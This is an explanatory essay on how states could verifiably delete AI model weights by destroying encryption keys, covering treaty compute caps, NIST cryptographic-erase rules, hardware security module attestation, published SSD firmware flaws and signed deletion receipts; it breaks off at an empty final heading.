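# Deleting AI model weights verifiably by destroying encryption keys before witnesses

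## Why would anyone delete a model by destroying a key?

Crypto-shredding makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key that decrypts it. The encrypted files can stay where they are, even on backup tapes or a forgotten server, because without the key they look like random data. iPhones already use this method. When an owner erases all of a phone's contents, the phone discards its keys, and the data left on it becomes unreadable almost at once. Governments could in principle use the same method to show one another that an AI model is permanently gone, although no published proposal for an AI agreement appears to work out the scheme in full.

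### A compute cap that reaches existing models

The need for such a method comes from proposals to cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. A limit on AI development may apply only to future models. Under the compute rules in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for instance, companies would train fewer new models but keep selling access to existing ones, with perhaps 70% of their compute reserved for that purpose.

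*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) went further. Article II of this draft treaty would have each state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Because the ban covers possession, a company that had already trained a larger model would hold something illegal once its government began to apply the treaty. Miotti also expects the threshold to come down as algorithms improve, and each reduction would require holders to give up models that had been lawful until then. Under the article on monitoring, states would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and let others check what those chips are doing, but the article contains no procedure for showing that an existing model has been deleted.

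A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses the same threshold but the opposite rule. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but leave older models in use. Scher and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a long halt to frontier development. By their count, between 50 and 100 models were already above the threshold in mid-2025. They would leave these models in use because developers have openly released many of them, and nobody can stop people from using a file that is already on their own computers. They argue that an agreement can still limit further training of those models, and they set that limit at 10^23 FLOP.

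As precedents for a cap below current levels, Scher and colleagues nonetheless cite treaties under which states gave up weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap, and START I, by their account, obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Observers can find a battleship named in a table and watch a shipyard cut it up. The MIRI draft similarly provides for certifying the destruction of AI chips, but not of models. Even a broken chip would count as working until an international technical body had certified its destruction.

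A party might insist on deletion because the other side could switch a suspended model back on. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls, then restored access. A model can also be useful to its owner without being on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer who trains a large "teacher" above the threshold, never deploys it, and uses it to produce a marketable smaller model below the threshold. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm just by running, an agreement has to control the running of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures. Deletion would remove the need for those measures, at least for the deleted model. States could instead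 keep a model locked away under joint guard, which has its own advantages and drawbacks.

### Copies, and the problem of proving absence

A party would have to delete the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, but no amount of knowledge about the model can replace the weights. Developers store weights as ordinary files. During training they also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, often together with the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights), so that a run can resume after a fault. As a result, many earlier versions of a finished model are also on disk. Monitoring can create more copies. Under the MIRI draft, parties would hand over checkpoints from monitored training runs, including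 the final model, whenever the technical body asked for them.

The files are large but easy to copy. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive, and a 10-gigabit network link carries that much in under half an hour. The copy is exact, so it works as well as the original, and copying leaves no trace in the original file. A server's log might record that someone read the file, but the party whose word is in doubt owns the server and can edit the log. Labels inside the file are also unreliable, since anyone can strip or forge provenance data, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes for open-weight models.

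An inspector who watches a company wipe a drive learns only about that drive. But the inspector wants to check that no copy survives on any storage device in the world, and no number of clean searches can make that certain. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes cooperative verification as a relation between a Prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance, and a Verifier, who draws inferences from all the available information. It lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the field's challenges. The asymmetry is extreme for deletion, because an honest Prover has no remaining weights to show the Verifier.

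The best evidence on how well inspectors could search for hidden copies of a model concerns AI chips, which are far easier to find than files. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch had identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to an owning company, but somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. A determined effort with inspectors and intelligence agencies could find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, and a drive stored in a drawer draws no power at all. The paper concludes that as facilities shrink, the search for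 hidden capacity is the first part of an AI agreement to become intractable.

Arms inspectors have usually had some physical signal to rely on. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. The article contrasts this with a model's behaviour, which nobody can determine from outside by examining its weights. Copies of a model seem at least as hard to identify by a physical signal, because a drive full of weights looks the same as a drive full of films.

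No inspection regime can provide certainty. States have signed treaties without it, but they have also left activities out of treaties because they lacked it. In the test-ban negotiations that ended in 1963, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about how much of that uncertainty to accept, which an essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, points out was a political judgment. The treaty they signed excluded underground tests, the only category that required intrusive verification. A duty to delete models could also be left out of a treaty if nobody can offer a way to check it.

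Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly addressed problems other than deletion. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out methods for locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that an evaluation used the right model, but not for verifying deletion. Where they discuss copies, they suggest keeping the weights from ever leaving a data centre and watching that data centre closely. Similarly, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same work, monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult but may be doable if developers can secure the weights from theft in a small number of data centres.

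This idea is promising because it replaces a search of the whole world with control over a few places. That control has to be stricter for deletion than for theft, because a party that has promised to delete a model may want to keep a copy, and it has free access to its own buildings. Even security against outsiders is in doubt. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND that found no AI company close to the level of security needed against the most capable states. Encryption offers a way to shrink what has to stay in one place.

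### What encryption changes

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable data, the ciphertext. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. In modern systems the method is public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key, which is a long random number. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so the key to a 2-terabyte model is about 60 billion times smaller than the model. Guessing the key is hopeless because there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

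Large systems normally use keys on two levels. A data key encrypts the weight files themselves, and a master key encrypts the data key. If W stands for the weights, d for the data key and m for the master key, the operator stores two things:

C = E_d(W), the encrypted weights

c = E_m(d), the encrypted data key

C and c can be stored on the same disk, since neither is usable without m. To load the model, a server sends c to the device that holds m, receives d in return, and decrypts C. This saves work because the master key is used to decrypt only a few bytes, not terabytes of weights. It also gives the operator a single point of control, since a training run may leave thousands of checkpoints, each with its own data key, and one master key can cover them all. If every copy of m is destroyed, nobody can recover d from c, and C stays unreadable unless someone already has d. A server that loaded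 the model an hour earlier, for example, may still have d in its memory.

The device that holds the master key is usually a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that generates, stores and uses keys without revealing them. A server can use the HSM to decrypt a data key but cannot retrieve the master key from it. Owners tend to keep backups of the master key in other HSMs, since they would otherwise lose all their data if one device failed, and every backup counts as a copy.

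A master key is easier to account for than model weights because nobody ever needs to see it. An HSM can generate the key in front of witnesses, do all the work that requires it, and finally erase it. The operators of some internet infrastructure already hold scripted sessions of this sort, known as key ceremonies. Weights can't be confined to one device in this way, because they have to be in usable form in the memory of every chip that runs the model. The key's small size, on its own, if anything makes it harder to account for, since a person can write 32 bytes on a card as 64 hexadecimal characters and carry it out in a pocket.

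### One claim becomes two

The party that gives up a model would like to prove the statement "no copy of this file exists". Every copy of the weights is either ciphertext or plaintext. Destroying the key deals with all the ciphertext at once, wherever it is, including copies that a thief took or that the owner has lost track of. What remains is to rule out the plaintext. The single statement can therefore give way to two others:

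1. No copy of this key exists.
2. Nobody ever made a plaintext copy of the weights outside the scheme.

"This key" in the first claim must include the master key, its backups, and any data key that still exists in decrypted form. "The scheme" in the second claim means the devices and procedures within which the weights are allowed to be in usable form, as they must be while the model is training or running.

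Together, the two claims establish slightly less than the original statement. They rule out any usable copy of the weights, but encrypted copies may survive in many places. That should be enough for an agreement, provided that the cipher holds and the operators encrypted everything properly. Inspectors then have to account for a small number of keys and satisfy themselves about the history of the weights from the first checkpoint onwards, but they don't have to look for files.

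Nobody can recall weights that have been published or leaked, so destroying a key would change nothing for those models. They include many of the models that Scher and colleagues counted above their threshold. For a model that has stayed private, both claims could be true, but the second is much harder to establish.

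## When does destroying a key erase the data it protects?

The idea of erasing data by destroying its key grew out of a problem with backup tapes. In the 1990s an institution might copy its whole file system to tape every month and keep the tapes indefinitely, sometimes at another site. Deleting a file removed it from the disk but not from the tapes, and an operator erasing it tape by tape could easily miss a copy. In *A Revocable Backup System*, Boneh and Lipton (1996) proposed backup software that encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. To erase the file from all the tapes at once, the system only has to delete the key.

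Boneh and Lipton wanted a deleted file to be unrecoverable even by its owner. In an ordinary encrypted file system the owner holds the key, so a court can order the owner to produce it. In their design only the operating system holds the key, so nobody can produce it once the system has erased it.

After a disk crash, the backup tapes would be useless without the keys, so the keys need a backup too. But the system can never erase a key that it has written to tape in readable form. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the list of keys under a master key, which the system replaces at every backup and never writes to tape unencrypted. A key that a user has erased remains in the list on the previous tape, but it becomes unreadable when the next backup replaces the master key, which takes at most 24 hours at a site with daily backups. An operator can preserve the current master key by writing it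 on paper and destroying the previous day's note. Alternatively, the site can encrypt it with the public key of an outside server, which creates a new key pair every day and erases the old private key.

Within months, Tim May objected on the cypherpunks mailing list (*Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, 1996) that keys are data too, so the scheme "just transfers the problem" from one set of data to another. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk that held the keys. Boneh and Lipton's software handles the copies it makes itself, but it can do nothing about an administrator who copies the whole disk by other means.

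Radia Perlman, then at Sun Microsystems, tried to take control of the keys away from the administrator. In *The Ephemerizer*, Perlman (2005) notes that backups keep data safe before it expires but make it hard to delete afterwards. In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, she describes the same conflict for keys, which somebody has to keep robustly for a time and then destroy in every copy. She gives that job to a specialised third party, the "ephemerizer", which the file's owner needs to trust only minimally. In an agreement between rival states, the third party would also have to satisfy a government that doesn't trust the owner.

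### The steps, and what can survive them

Current systems follow the same pattern, with a master key m protecting a data key d. For a model, the steps are:

1. A random number generator produces a fresh 256-bit data key, d.
2. The server encrypts the weights with d and writes only the ciphertext, C, to disk.
3. The HSM encrypts, or "wraps", d under m, and the server stores the result, c, beside C.
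4. The server erases its own copy of d, and does so again after each later use.
5. To delete the model, the operator destroys m in every device and every backup that holds it.

After the last step, only C and c should remain. Someone who has both can try to guess one of the keys, look for a flaw in the cipher, or search for a copy of d or m that the operator missed. Mistakes in the earlier steps make this easier. A predictable random number generator leaves fewer keys to try. If the server crashes before erasing d, the crash report may contain d.

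Routine changes of master key can also leave the weights recoverable. Operators usually change master keys without re-encrypting terabytes of data. The HSM unwraps d with the old master key m₁ and wraps it again under a new one, m₂, which gives c₂ = E_m₂(d). But d stays the same, and c₁ = E_m₁(d) may survive on a backup. Anyone who has c₁ and m₁ can recover the weights even after the operator destroys m₂. Deletion therefore requires destroying every master key that ever wrapped d.

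Keys that a system computes from other keys raise a similar difficulty. Boneh and Lipton mention a trick, which they credit to Steven Bellovin, for storing fewer keys. The system replaces an expired key k with f(k), where f is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody can then recover k from f(k), but someone who had secretly kept one old key could compute all the later ones. If a master key is computed from a stored seed in this way, destroying the key achieves nothing while the seed survives.

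### What NIST requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this method cryptographic erase and sets out rules for it in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), also known as SP 800-88. NIST published the second revision on 26 September 2025, after a public draft in July. Sanitising a storage device means making its data infeasible to access with a given level of effort. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard class cryptographic erase as a "purge" technique, which means it should withstand state-of-the-art laboratory methods of the kind a nation state might have. For cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical drives, cryptographic erase may be the only workable option.

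The draft says an organisation should not use cryptographic erase if encryption began after sensitive data had reached the device and nobody had sanitised the device first, or if it doesn't know whether this happened. Otherwise, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise considering the technique when all the data, including virtual copies, was encrypted before storage, and when the organisation knows where the keys are on the device and can sanitise those places. It also has to sanitise every copy of the keys that encrypted the data, and be able to sanitise the wrapping keys. Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices.

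The draft warns separately about keys held outside the device, since anyone with a backup or escrowed copy might later use it to recover the data. It accepts cryptographic erase in such cases only if the organisation has a high level of confidence in how and where it kept those keys. Some newer drives always depend on outside keys. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) describes drives that can encrypt each write with a different key, so that an owner can erase one person's records and keep everyone else's. A separate appliance holds the keys, and the drive loses its copies whenever it loses power. To check that data on such a drive was gone, an inspector would have to examine the appliance. An inspector of a scheme for model weights would likewise have to examine the HSMs that held the master key, since the ciphertext would be stored elsewhere.

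The final text rearranged this material, so the draft's wording may not be in force. According to NIST (2025), the final revision widens the range of keys that an organisation may destroy to erase data, refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 for zeroization (the erasure of keys inside a cryptographic device), and clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". BitRaser's *NIST 800 88 R2 media sanitization guidelines*, a summary by an erasure software vendor, adds that the final text calls for at least 128 bits of security strength. It also reports that organisations must sanitise derivation keys as well as wrapping keys, and document how they handled the keys and any errors.

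Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote their draft for organisations that want to get rid of their own data. Such an organisation can reasonably ask itself whether it is confident that no backup key exists. In an agreement between rivals, the other side must answer that question, although it was not there when the keys were made. It cannot find the answer by examining the drive, because cryptographic erase leaves the stored ciphertext untouched. For assurance, the draft relies on "due diligence" about the process. It also warns that if an organisation loses track of its media, its certificates show only that it sanitised particular items, not that it sanitised everything. A certificate for one HSM would have the same limitation.

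### How long the ciphertext stays unreadable

If the operator has met all these conditions, an attacker can only guess the key or break the cipher. For AES-256, the usual choice, a machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would take roughly 4 × 10^51 years to try them all (1.16 × 10^77 keys, divided by 10^18 and by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year), and on average half that to find the right one. The same machine would try every key of DES, a common cipher in 1996 with a 56-bit key, in less than a tenth of a second. Because backups stay in storage for a long time, Boneh and Lipton recommended longer keys than usual and suggested applying triple DES twice, for a 224-bit key.

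A quantum computer could search for a key faster. Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum method for guessing a key, needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, which is 2^128 steps for AES-256. At 10^18 steps a second, far faster than anyone expects such a machine to run, the search would still take about 10^13 years. Using a million machines would shorten it only by a factor of a thousand, compared with a factor of a million for an ordinary search. For AES-128, Grover's algorithm would need only 2^64 steps, which would take almost 600,000 years at a million steps a second but 18 seconds at 10^18. A scheme meant to last for decades therefore has good reason to use 256-bit keys throughout.

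The greater danger is in how operators wrap or transmit the data key. Many systems use public-key encryption, usually RSA or a method based on elliptic curves, which lets a server wrap a new data key with a public key while the matching private key stays in an HSM. But a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute the private key from the public one. The computation needed grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so longer RSA keys would not give lasting protection.

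Suppose a developer wraps the data key d with an RSA public key and later destroys the private key in front of witnesses. Even if the ceremony is flawless, years later someone with a quantum computer, the public key and the wrapped data key could reconstruct the private key, recover d and decrypt the weights. Boneh and Lipton's outside server, which uses daily key pairs, would be open to this attack if it used RSA. The attack doesn't work against an AES master key, because there is no public key from which anyone could compute it.

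Network traffic creates the same risk. If a server once received d over a connection that relied on elliptic curves, a rival who had recorded the traffic could decrypt it later and recover d, however well the operator had wrapped d on disk. The rival could have stolen the ciphertext at any time before the deletion, and storing a few terabytes for thirty years costs very little. Under a lasting cap on training, even a model that old could be worth decrypting, because it could still be more capable than anything anyone was allowed to build. Operators can avoid the problem by wrapping data keys only with AES-256 and protecting key transfers with public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. They have to do so from the start, because switching later doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

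### Drives that did not keep their keys properly

Attackers rarely need to break AES, because they can look for mistakes in how a product handles its keys. Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-encrypting deception*, examined solid-state drives that encrypt everything written to them and can, in theory, wipe themselves instantly by erasing their data key. The drives came from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018.

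Meijer and van Gastel assumed an attacker who had a switched-off drive but not its password. They obtained the firmware, the software that runs inside the drive, from the manufacturers' updates or from the drives themselves. They reverse-engineered the machine code to learn how each drive checked a password and where it kept its keys. To confirm their findings, they took control of the drive's processor. They did this through a debugging port on the Crucial MX100's circuit board. The manufacturer had disabled that port on the later MX300, so they altered the start-up code in a separate memory chip instead.

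The data key on the MX100 did not depend on the password. The drive compared a hash of the password with a stored value and, if they matched, used a key that it already had. Meijer and van Gastel changed the comparison so that it always succeeded, and the drive opened with any password. The MX200 had very similar firmware and the same weakness. Because a drive like this can reach the data key d without the password, forgetting the password would not erase the data, even though the password appears to be the master key m.

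The MX300 had a better design, in which the drive needed the password to unwrap a shared key and the shared key to unwrap the data keys. However, when Windows set up BitLocker encryption on the drive, the firmware also stored the shared key in more than a dozen other slots, protected only by a password made of zeros. Anyone who could run code on the drive could open one of those slots. The Sandisk X600 had different firmware but, in many configurations, also kept a spare copy of its shared key, protected by a block of zeros. In both cases the cipher worked as intended, but the drive held an extra copy of the shared key that its owner didn't know about.

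The study also describes ways a drive might keep an old key after replacing it. Flash memory wears out with use, so many drives spread out their writes by storing a new version of a record in a different place from the old one. If a drive stores its keys this way, an earlier, unprotected copy may remain until something else overwrites it. A drive might also save the contents of its memory, including keys, when it enters a low-power sleep state, and fail to erase the saved copy on waking. Meijer and van Gastel found that the Crucial drives stored their keys in a separate chip that did not spread out its writes, so the first problem did not affect them.

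The study is indirect evidence about deletion because it tested whether an attacker could open a locked drive, not whether the drive's erase command worked. A drive with a useless password check might still overwrite its data key correctly. But the study gives reason to doubt that a manufacturer's description or a drive's outward behaviour can establish how many copies of a key exist. The compliance tests for Opal, the main industry standard for such drives, check only that a drive responds correctly to certain commands. Meijer and van Gastel had to reverse-engineer the firmware to find the flaws, and an inspector would need at least that much access.

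TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reported that Crucial had released new firmware for all its affected drives, and that Samsung had updated its portable models and advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. The vendor statements collected by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, list Western Digital as affected. Seagate said its certified drives were not affected.

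A scheme can depend less on any one device by requiring several. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), a paper on safeguarding cryptocurrency, considers deletion on a single device unreliable because of malware, supply-chain tampering and signals that leak from the hardware. It recommends spreading control of the key over several devices that must all take part in using it, so that one successful deletion makes the key useless. If each of three devices had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing to delete its part, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. That calculation doesn't hold for devices with nearly the same firmware, such as the MX100 and MX200, because they are likely to fail in the same way. The paper therefore favours a mix of different hardware.

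### Proofs about an attacker who comes later

Cryptographers have also tried to define when key destruction succeeds. One of the fullest attempts comes from work on public blockchains, where anyone can copy the data and nobody can delete it. The drafters of a treaty on model weights would have to assume much the same about the encrypted weights. *SoK: Cryptographic Erasure on Public Ledgers* (Aikebaier, 2026) surveys designs that leave the blockchain unchanged and destroy the keys needed to read it.

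Aikebaier starts from a standard test for encryption, IND-CCA. An adversary chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to work out which it is. The adversary may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. A scheme is secure if no feasible adversary does noticeably better than guessing. Aikebaier's version, Destruction-IND-CCA, extends the test over the life of a key. The adversary can take over custodians one after another, choosing each based on what earlier ones revealed, and can accumulate partial leaks from the hardware as custodians replace old keys with new ones. After the key is destroyed, the adversary attacks using what it has collected. This adversary is much like a state that has spied on a rival's key custody for years and holds a copy of the encrypted weights.

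Aikebaier gives an explicit upper bound on the adversary's chance of success when a single custodian holds the key. Under threshold custody, where several custodians hold shares of the key and a set number of them can rebuild it, the bound grows each time they renew their shares. One plausible reason is that each renewal gives the adversary another chance to collect leaks. The real risk may not grow as fast as the bound, but the bound suggests that operators of a scheme meant to run for many years should count its renewals. Aikebaier also proves an impossibility result for designs that rely on delay alone, such as a time lock that opens after a fixed period.

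These results come from a recent preprint by a single author, Aikebaier, who works for a company called Nexum Ledger. After review for a privacy conference, Aikebaier rewrote the formal part and weakened one claim. The earlier version said the definition was equivalent to the legal standard for erasure, while the revised version says only that meeting the definition is sufficient. Aikebaier fully proved the threshold result only during these revisions.

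Another preprint, *Forget the Lineage* (2026), gives a more concrete bound for a narrower problem, the memory of AI agents. Its system derives many keys from a tree of random 256-bit seeds and forgets an item by removing the seeds that lead to its key. In the paper's idealised model, an adversary learns nothing about a forgotten key unless it guesses one of at most |Φ|(n + 1) hidden seeds, where |Φ| is the number of forgotten items and n is set by the size of the tree. For a million forgotten items and n = 32, that limit is 33 million seeds, and an adversary who made 2^100 guesses would have a chance of about 4 in 10^40 of finding any of them. Ordinary deletion, which removes an item from view but keeps the keys, fails the same test immediately. Both preprints assume that the honest parties erase everything the protocol requires, which can't be verified mathematically.

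European regulators have had to decide whether destroying a key counts as erasing the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. Aikebaier reads the EDPB as treating data as erased once it is unrecoverable. Encryption alone does not satisfy the regulators. The newsletter Enterprise OnChain reported that, under the 2025 draft, encrypted personal data remains subject to the law and that the EDPB expects advances in decryption to expose it eventually. In the draft, the EDPB preferred that personal data be stored off the blockchain, where its holder can delete it, with only a hash or a reference on the chain. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the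 final version still discourages firms from storing personal data on a chain. Parties to an AI agreement could not follow that advice completely, because a rival may already have a copy of the encrypted weights. They would have to choose a cipher that they expect to remain secure for longer than the model is useful.

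## What can be proved about the destruction of a key?

A strong cipher only helps if every copy of the key is gone, but an operator who has destroyed a key has nothing left to show a sceptical rival. The rival can ask for a signed statement from the device that held the key, or test the device. Quantum physics also allows a kind of proof that ordinary data can't provide.

### How an HSM holds a key

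An HSM generates a master key with its own random number generator and stores it with attributes that determine what users may do with it. In PKCS#11, a programming standard that most HSMs support, one attribute controls whether users can export the key. An operator can switch export off but can't switch it back on. Because the operator could have exported the key before switching export off, the standard also includes two attributes that only the device can set. One shows whether export has been off for the key's whole life, and the other shows whether the device generated the key itself.

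Many HSMs can sign a statement of these attributes, a form of attestation that someone outside the room can check. The manufacturer gives each device a private attestation key and a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier who checks the signature and the certificate learns that a genuine device of a certain model holds a key with those attributes. The verifier also has to confirm that this key protects the weights, because otherwise the operator could attest to an unrelated key and later destroy that one in front of witnesses. The verifier could, for example, watch the HSM unwrap the data key and a server use it to decrypt the weight files.

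An attestation of this kind describes a key that the HSM still holds. After the key is destroyed, the HSM can at most sign a statement that it no longer holds the key, which does not show whether another device has a copy.

### Backups and zeroization

A key that has always been non-exportable can still exist in several HSMs, because manufacturers provide ways to back it up to another of their devices. Typically, administrators first load the same secret into both HSMs, often from a set of smart cards. The first HSM then encrypts the key so that only devices with that secret can decrypt it, and the second stores it with the same attributes, including non-exportability.

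Other products keep their keys outside the HSM, as encrypted files on an ordinary server, and load each one when a user needs it. Anyone with access to the server can copy those files. Deleting a file does not destroy the key while some device or set of smart cards can still decrypt a copy. A verifier would have to know how many devices and cards ever existed and where each one is now. An operator could avoid the problem by disabling all backups, but would then risk losing the model.

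Zeroization erases keys on only one device. FIPS 140-3 takes its zeroization requirements from ISO/IEC 19790, which has four security levels. At level 1, the operator may erase the keys by following a procedure. At levels 2 and 3, the device itself must erase its unprotected keys, for example by overwriting them with zeros or random data, and must signal when it has finished. At level 4, the erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt, and it must include keys stored in encrypted form. Many HSMs also erase their keys automatically when someone tries to open the case.

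Independent laboratories test products against the standard, which gives better evidence than a manufacturer's own description. But they examine a particular design and firmware version, not the individual HSM that later holds the key to a model. *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2016) recounts tests from 2012 in which the built-in erase commands of several solid-state drives were completely ineffective because of software bugs. The testers had filled each drive with recognisable patterns, run its erase command, taken the drive apart and read the raw memory. Inspectors could test a random sample of HSMs in the same way. Physically destroying an HSM after zeroization removes any doubt about whether its erase command worked, but not about its sister devices.

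### Deleting a key in Amazon's cloud

A customer who asks Amazon's Key Management Service to delete a master key has to wait between 7 and 30 days, with 30 as the default. Nobody can use the key during that time, but the customer can still cancel the request. The delay protects customers from losing their data by accident. Under an AI agreement, the model would be suspended rather than deleted until the waiting period ended.

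The service stores encrypted copies of each key in Amazon's own storage, rather than keeping the key in one particular HSM, and its HSMs decrypt the copies when needed. A customer can also replicate a key in several regions, in which case Amazon won't delete the original until the customer has deleted all the replicas. Customers who generate a key themselves and import it can have Amazon remove it at once, but they remain responsible for their own copy.

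After the waiting period, the customer can see that the key is gone from the account and that the log has an entry for its deletion. Amazon produces both records, and the customer can't inspect the HSMs or the stored copies. Google's comparable service lets customers download an HSM's signed attestation about a key, but the attestation is evidence of how the key was created.

This is enough for most customers, because Amazon has little to gain from secretly keeping a key. A foreign government would have more reason to worry, since Amazon is subject to American law and the American government might want the model preserved.

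### What the verifier still has to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer that certified the device. A dishonest manufacturer could certify an attestation key held by an ordinary computer, which could then sign any statement. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from a genuine HSM could also sign any statement. The manufacturer also writes the firmware, which might contain an undocumented command for exporting keys.

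The random number generator is even harder to check. An HSM could produce its "random" numbers by encrypting a counter with a secret that the manufacturer knows. The output would pass every statistical test, yet the manufacturer could recompute the master key years after the operator had erased every copy. Hao and colleagues say that letting users audit a device's random numbers is still a largely unsolved problem. Both sides of an agreement could contribute random data for the HSM to mix into the key, but they would then have to trust the firmware to mix it properly.

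In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, security researchers at the cryptocurrency company Ledger, reported that they had taken full control of a major manufacturer's hardware security module (HSM) remotely and without logging in. They could extract its secrets and install modified firmware that survived later updates. The manufacturer released a fix, but someone could have exploited the flaw before then, so a verifier would have reason to doubt older attestations from that type of HSM.

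Hao and colleagues regard a tamper-resistant device as useful so long as breaking into it costs much more than the data is worth. That test may be reasonable for a company's files, but a state that wanted to keep a frontier model could spend far more than an ordinary thief. The state would also own the HSM and could work on it undisturbed. Aikebaier, whose definition of key destruction allows for both leaking HSMs and coerced custodians, lists among the field's open problems how much leakage a custody scheme can tolerate and how to audit a key's whole life without relying on a central authority.

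### A signed receipt for deletion

Hao and colleagues point out that in almost all deletion systems, the user sends a delete command and the device replies with a single bit for success or failure. An HSM's signal after zeroization is a reply of this sort. They propose a design in which the device must commit to more than one bit, an idea they take from electronic voting, where officials faced a similar problem because voters couldn't inspect the machines' software.

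Their design relies on elliptic-curve cryptography. It starts with a public point G on a curve. The device picks a secret number x and publishes X = x·G. Computing X from x is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly compute x from X. To encrypt a file, the device does the following:

1. It picks a fresh random number r and stores R = r·G with the file.
2. It computes S = r·X, which equals x·R.
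3. It hashes S to obtain the file's encryption key, encrypts the file and erases r.

The device can later recover S from x and R and use S to decrypt the file. Once the device has erased x, nobody can recover S from what remains.

The user can check that the device encrypted a file honestly. A dishonest device could compress the file before encrypting it and use the saved space to hide the file's key, encrypted under a key that belongs to an intelligence agency. The user wouldn't notice, because the ciphertext would have the expected length and decrypt correctly, but the agency could still decrypt the file after x was deleted. To detect this, the user can ask the device to reveal S and prove that it computed S from the same x as X. The proof reveals nothing else about x. With S, the user can work out the file's key and check every byte of the ciphertext.

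This check would be awkward for model weights, because revealing S gives the auditor the key to that file. A developer could mix dummy files in with the real ones, so that the device couldn't tell them apart during encryption, and let a rival audit only the dummies. If the device cheated on one file in a hundred, an audit of a hundred random files would catch it about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). A device that hid a key in only one crucial checkpoint would probably go undetected.

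When the user orders deletion, the device overwrites the private key x and returns a signed message containing the word "Delete" and the public key X. If x later turns up, anyone can confirm that x·G equals X and that the device had promised to erase x. Hao and colleagues built a working version on a smart card with a 5-megahertz processor. Deletion took 0.73 seconds and an audit took almost 11 seconds, mainly because the card had no built-in support for one type of multiplication.

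If the key resurfaces, the signature is therefore evidence that the deletion failed, but it can never prove that the deletion succeeded. The prospect of such evidence may deter a manufacturer that sells thousands of devices and owes compensation for faulty ones. But a state that had secretly kept the key would use it in private, so the evidence would never appear. The evidence can also be misleading, because an owner who breaks into the device can copy the key, then order its deletion and claim that the device failed. Hao and colleagues accept this because the owner would still have shown that the device wasn't tamper-resistant.

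Two exclusions in their threat model matter more for an agreement between states. They exclude a trapdoor built into a single customer's unit, assuming that a manufacturer would put it in every unit it sells, but a government might well order a special batch of HSMs. They also exclude users who save the plaintext elsewhere, since this "trivially breaks" every deletion method based on cryptography, but a party that promised to delete a model could do the same with the weights.

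The elliptic curve is a further weakness, since a large quantum computer could compute x from X, just as it could recover an RSA private key. Anyone who did so could decrypt the files and produce false evidence against the device. A scheme could avoid this by using an AES master key m. The HSM would publish a hash of m when it creates the key, and later sign a message saying that it has deleted the key whose hash it published. If m is a random 256-bit number, nobody could feasibly recover it from the hash. The parties would still need another way to audit the encryption.

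### Making a device fill its memory

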